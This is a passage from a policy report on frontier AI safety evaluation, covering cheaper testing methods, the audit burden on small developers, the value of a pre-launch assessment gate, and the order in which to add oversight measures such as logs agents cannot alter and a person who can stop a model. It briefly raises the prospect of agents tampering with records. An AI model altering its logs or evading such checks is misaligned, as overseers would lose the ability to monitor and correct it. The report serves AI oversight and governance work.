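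Testers can also reduce the number of attempts with successive halving, which means trying many options briefly and keeping only the best for longer tests. Suppose they want to know which of 16 scaffolds makes a model most dangerous, and they have 80 tasks. Running every scaffold on every task takes 1,280 attempts. Instead, they could try all 16 on 10 tasks, the best 8 on 10 more, the best 4 on another 20, and the best 2 on the last 40. That takes 400 attempts, and the two finalists still complete all 80 tasks.

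*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reached its target for choosing a good agent on one software benchmark at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. But choosing a good agent is easier than showing that none is dangerous. Early rounds can also eliminate a scaffold that starts slowly but does best on long tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for hacking. Testers could guard against this by including a few long tasks in the first round.

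Automated testing has its own risks. Questions that never change may leak into a model's training data. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. An AI grader may also share the blind spots of the model it is grading. Brundage and colleagues favour automating as much testing as possible, but they think people also need to try to break a model in loosely structured ways to find new kinds of failure. A reasonable compromise is to run automated tests on every update, have people recheck a random sample of the results, and replace some of the questions each quarter.

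### The burden on small developers

Four audits at $300,000 each would take 24% of a start-up's yearly budget of $5 million, but the same $1.2 million is trivial for a company that spends billions. A law that required identical audits from both would favour the larger companies, whose models cause the most concern.

Brundage and colleagues would apply their lowest level of audit to all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They would expect the next level only from the most advanced companies, such as those that had, in the past year, built a system within three months of the state of the art. Neither level would apply to a start-up more than a year behind. It could run a cheap screening test on each model and pay for an outside assessment only if the score came close to a danger threshold.

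A company that adapts somebody else's model could also rely on the original assessment and test only what it changed, provided the original developer shares enough of its results to serve as a baseline. Small companies should not be exempt from everything, though, because a small team can publish weights that turn out to be dangerous. The duty to report incidents can apply to everyone, since it is a small burden when there are none to report.

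### Why the release gate should stay

A launch has a public date, so if the law requires a published assessment first, anyone can see whether the company complied. That is a reason to keep the launch test, though a developer subject to so many other checks might ask to drop it, especially if outside evaluators already work in its offices.

A launch also gives outsiders leverage, because the company wants to release the model on a particular date. Before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Apollo Research decided it needed much more time to develop the right experiments and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, so readers knew the assessment was missing. An evaluator who runs out of time during a routine internal review may have no similar occasion to make that public.

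Recent arrangements at companies show how weak an outsider's position can be without that leverage. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

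Evaluators' leverage at launch is also limited as long as testing is voluntary. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short testing periods and poor access because they have to stay on good terms with the companies. Testers also face pressure to finish once a company has announced a launch date. Both problems are reasons to strengthen the pre-launch check. A law could set a minimum testing period and require companies to publish any evaluator's refusal to give an opinion.

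### What to add first

A developer that already has a launch test and can't afford everything else should start with the cheap measures that the others depend on. These measures, which require no new evaluation, are logs that agents can't alter, a named person who can stop a model at any hour, a channel for reporting incidents, and a few thousand replies saved from the tested version.

The check before wide internal use should usually come next, even though in the example it covers 90 days and the re-test after the new scaffolding covers 106. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models, and a first version of the check can take only a day.

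After that, the developer should automate the comparison of each update with the last fully tested version. The re-test with new tools can come later for a model that scored far below the danger threshold, but it should come before the automated comparisons for one that scored close to it. Deeper audits of the whole company come last because they cost the most and need evaluators, who are already scarce.

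Some developers should use a different order. A company whose models are well behind the frontier, and whose staff use them only for routine work, faces less risk from internal use and should put re-tests first. A developer that publishes its weights should spend most of its money on a worst-case test before publication, because it can't move users back to an earlier version afterward.
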